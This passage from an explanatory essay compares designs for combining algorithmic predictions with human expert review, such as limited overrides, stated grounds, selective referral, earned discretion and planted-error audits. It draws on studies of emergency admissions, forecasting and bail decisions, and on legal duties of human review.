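A parole interviewer, for example, would meet the prisoner and rate the risk of a new crime from 1 to 5. The agency would check how well past ratings predicted new crimes by released prisoners, and use the results to set the rating's weight relative to the criminal record. The rating would get a large weight if interviewers notice something useful that the record lacks. If their ratings are mostly noise, as the Pennsylvania interviewers' seem to have been, the weight would be near zero and the ratings would do little harm.

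Experts can know something useful that a rule misses, even if they predict less accurately than the rule. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points table based on nine facts, predicts which patients will need treatment. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. The doctors were right 55% of the time, mainly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission.

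The test compares pairs of patients with the same nine facts. Suppose the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only the first turned out to need urgent treatment. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If the doctors had no information beyond those facts, swaps would help about as often as they hurt. Among 1,000 matched pairs, a swap would have hurt in 42 and helped in 2, so the doctors apparently knew something that the score lacked.

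Part of that result may come from how the study defined a bad outcome, which included urgent hospital treatment that only admitted patients could get. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on that treatment, and that readmissions reveal patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. These points reduce the problem, but a discharged patient who recovered at home would still count as safe even if a specialist would have treated him.

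*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same patients, tried mechanical synthesis. It sorted patients into seven groups whose members simple models could not tell apart, then used the doctor's decision to adjust the prediction within each group. On 724 new patients, the average squared error was 0.136 with the doctors' decisions and 0.144 without them, which was not a significant improvement. But a yes-or-no decision is a crude input, especially when doctors admit 86% of patients. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) notes that the same procedure can take richer inputs, such as free text.

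Mechanical synthesis works poorly in broken-leg cases. If an expert's rating can change the formula's prediction by at most ten percentage points, an expert who sees Professor X in a hip cast can lower the professor's predicted chance of going to the movies only from 84% to 74%, so the formula will still predict that he goes.

### Limits on the size or number of overrides

When a forecast is a quantity, an agency can limit how far a reviewer may move it. If the limit is five points, the reviewer can increase or reduce the forecast's error by at most five points. For yes-or-no decisions, the agency can limit the number of overrides instead. If a rule is right 80% of the time and the reviewer may override 2% of cases, the final accuracy will be between 78% and 82%. Both limits guard against reviewers who override too freely, but they also restrict reviewers who are right.

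Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept such limits. Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a math test from nine facts about each student. They could rely on a statistical model that used the same facts, and the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. These are the shares who chose the model in two experiments:

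| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | First experiment (288 people) | Second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

People wanted some control but cared little about how much. Those who could adjust the forecasts by at most two percentiles moved them by an average of 1.3 percentiles.

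A third experiment, with 818 people, measured the effect on accuracy more directly. In its second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.90 percentiles for those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 18.20 for those who used the model unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average error was 20.25 for those who adjusted freely and 24.50 for those who relied on their own forecasts. More careful people may have chosen the limited method, but in the first round the researchers assigned methods at random. In that round, free adjustment was significantly less accurate than the model alone, while limited adjustment fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

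The limit therefore seems to prevent some of the damage without making people better than the model. These participants had no facts that the model lacked, so they had little chance of improving on it. A caseworker with private information might improve on it, but a tight limit would prevent her from correcting large errors. If she knows that a forecast is 40 points too high, a two-point limit still leaves it 38 points too high. A quota could likewise leave many errors uncorrected when a database fault gives hundreds of families wrong scores in the same week.

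*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output slightly. Letting people influence the algorithm's design reduced their aversion much less. Staff may therefore resist mechanical synthesis even when it predicts well, although helping to design an algorithm is not the same as rating each case.

### Overrides only on stated grounds

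An agency can also list the reasons a reviewer may depart from the rule. The strongest reasons are that an input is wrong or that the case has a decisive fact the rule doesn't use. The reviewer has to name the reason and point to the evidence. If an input is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and the software recalculates the score, so nobody has to make a forecast. If the rule omits a decisive fact, the reviewer may replace the prediction. Any other disagreement leaves the prediction unchanged.

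Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score doesn't count them. A patient's record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask. Under this design, the doctor could admit a low-scoring patient because of blood thinners, but not because the patient's pulse seemed worrying, since the score already counts it.

Limiting overrides to stated grounds is meant to stop reviewers from reweighing facts the rule has already used, while still letting them act on information it lacks. The evidence for this limit is indirect. Hotline workers in Allegheny County rejected many wrong scores, while most bail judges with unlimited discretion did worse than their algorithm, but neither study compared overrides limited to stated grounds with unrestricted ones.

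Reviewers might also present an ordinary disagreement as an exception, which is easy if the list includes a vague entry such as "unusual circumstances". An auditor can check whether the file supports the fact the reviewer cited and whether the rule already used it. If one reason comes up in a tenth of all cases, it is no longer rare, and the agency probably has enough data to add it to the rule.

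### Sending people only the cases where they do better

Under selective referral, the rule decides some kinds of cases alone and a person decides the rest. To choose which cases to refer, the agency groups past cases that the rule treats alike, has experts judge the same cases, and compares the experts' accuracy with the rule's in each group. It then refers only cases from the groups in which the experts were more accurate.

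It might seem simpler to refer the cases where the rule is least confident. But low confidence shows only that the rule can't predict the outcome, not that a person can. Consider two invented groups of 100 patients each:

| Risk according to the rule | Rule right | Doctor right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 88 | 8 |

The outcome in the 50% group may depend on luck or on facts that nobody can observe. In the 20% group, where the rule's predictions are more certain, the doctor does better than the rule by asking about blood thinners. A prediction can also look certain because of a fault, as when missing records make a family look safe.

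Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts of a case a person should judge. They used up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a formula combined these ratings with human ratings to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it. The formula predicted about as well with human ratings on three aspects as with human ratings on all ten.

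On each of the three aspects, the human ratings had to vary in ways the model's ratings did not track, and that variation had to help predict the score. Choosing the aspects where the model's ratings differed most from people's gave much worse results. If a model always rates originality 0.2 too high, its rating differs from people's on every paper, but a formula can correct this by subtracting 0.2. Tan and colleagues caution that their figures are probably optimistic, because they used a language model to extract the human ratings from written reviews.

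The study of bleeding patients tested referring whole cases to doctors. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone, or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues highlight one that leaves a single group to doctors and automates 86% of decisions. Under that policy, the hospital would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who did not. Doctors admitted 99.7% and 77.0%.

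About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, so for every 1,000 patients, this policy would miss about ten more who go on to have one and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. The policy does more good than harm only if missing such a patient is less than about 14 times as bad as admitting someone unnecessarily. Medical guidelines are stricter and recommend that algorithms catch at least 99% of patients who will have a bad outcome.

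It is also unclear how much the doctors contributed. Across all 3,617 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have caught 97% of bad outcomes and admitted about 57% of the other patients, almost the same result without any doctor. The highlighted policy's results may be partly due to luck, because the researchers compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients.

Targeting reviewers' time may save less of it than an agency hopes. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, directed human answers to the survey questions where those answers reduced error most. In a real survey with 68 questions, this matched the accuracy of dividing answers evenly among the questions, with at most 4.5% fewer answers. They were estimating averages rather than deciding cases, but referring only some cases to reviewers also saves little time if reviewers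 are about equally useful in every case.

An agency that adopts referral also stops learning how well people would do on the automated cases, unless it sends a small random share of those cases to experts.

### Discretion that reviewers earn

About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did better than the algorithm, so a court might let only such judges override it. To identify them, the court would record the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision and the reason for every override, then track the outcome. Judges whose overrides beat the break-even point would keep their discretion. The others would follow the algorithm, or could depart from it only on stated grounds.

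But individual records are short. Suppose a reviewer has made 200 overrides, the agency knows the outcome of every one, and 90 were right. That is 45%, and it means 20 fewer correct predictions than if the reviewer had made no overrides. But the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's long-run rate is about 38% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the overrides may be harmful, roughly neutral, or slightly helpful. A reviewer whose overrides are right exactly half the time in the long run would have a record this bad or worse about 9% of the time, so an agency with 30 such reviewers should expect two or three records like this by chance.

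If the rate stayed at 45%, the agency would need about 400 overrides before the interval excluded 50%. A reviewer who sees 400 cases a year and overrides a tenth of them would take ten years to make that many.

In the meantime, whether this reviewer should keep discretion depends on who has the burden of proof, since the reviewer hasn't earned it and the agency can't yet prove that it does harm. The best estimate is still 45%, which is a mild reason to follow the rule.

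Considering how much harm each kind of error does can settle the matter sooner. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, overrides that raise alarms help on balance when more than 20% of them are correct, but overrides that dismiss alarms help only when more than 80% are. The whole interval lies between these two thresholds, so the reviewer has almost certainly done harm if all 200 overrides dismissed alarms and almost certainly helped if they all raised them.

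Selective labels can make the record much less informative. Suppose 120 of the 200 overrides jailed people whom the rule would have released, so nobody can check whether the reviewer was right about them. If the reviewer was right in 50 of the other 80, the share of correct overrides among all 200 could be anywhere from 25% to 85%, even before allowing for chance. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, an agency could let the rule's decision stand in a random sample of the cases that a reviewer wants to override, and record the outcomes. It could hardly do that with a defendant whom a judge considers violent.

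### Judging first, and planted errors

Seeing a rule's output influences a reviewer's judgment. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had not seen it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

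An agency can keep the check independent by having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the rule's output, then look at the facts again if the two disagree. But when the rule is better than the reviewer, judging first means judging without useful guidance. In the same experiment, seeing the forecast seems to have kept people from making very large errors. Judging first is most useful when the agency has a plan for disagreements, such as entering both predictions into a formula or checking the inputs for mistakes.

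Reviewers may also stop paying attention, especially if the algorithm is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 resumes each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with better AI spent less time and effort on the resumes and assessed them less accurately than those with worse AI.

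An agency can measure a reviewer's attention by mixing cases with planted errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches, while making sure that none of the planted cases affects anyone. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The agency also has to count how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

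Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing a reviewer's miss rate on the algorithm's own errors with their miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but 40% of the algorithm's, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the reviewer and the algorithm tend to go wrong on the same cases. A good score on planted errors would then overstate the protection that review provides. The proposal doesn't show how common this problem is.

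### Data, time and legal duties

The designs place different demands on an agency, and not all of them would satisfy a law that requires human review:

| Design | Outcome data | Reviewer time | Enough cases | Could it meet a duty of human review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating as an input | Needed to set the weight | A rating for every case | Enough to estimate one more weight | Probably not, since the expert can't change the result |
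| Limited overrides | Not needed to start | Depends on how many cases people look at | No minimum | Only if the limit still allows a different decision |
| Stated grounds | Not needed to start, but needed to test each ground | A check of the facts | No minimum, though rare grounds are hard to test | Sometimes, depending on the grounds |
| Selective referral | Needed for both the rule and the experts | Only the referred cases | Many in every group | Not for the automated cases |
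| Earned discretion | Needed for each override | Full review, plus record keeping | Hundreds of overrides per reviewer | Yes, if every case reaches someone with discretion |
| Judging first, with planted errors | Not needed for errors of fact | The most, since reviewers judge every case unaided | Dozens of planted errors per reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer can still change the result |

An agency with no outcome data can start with stated grounds and planted errors. An agency with plenty of data but few reviewers would benefit more from selective referral.

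The last column depends on the wording of each law. Stated grounds fit the corroboration that California's SB 947 requires. Selective referral would leave many decisions based solely on automation, so under the GDPR it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. A strict limit on overrides would conflict with the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to reverse a system's output, unless someone else in the agency keeps that power. SB 1120 is the most restrictive of these laws, but an insurer could still use selective referral for approvals, which that law doesn't cover.
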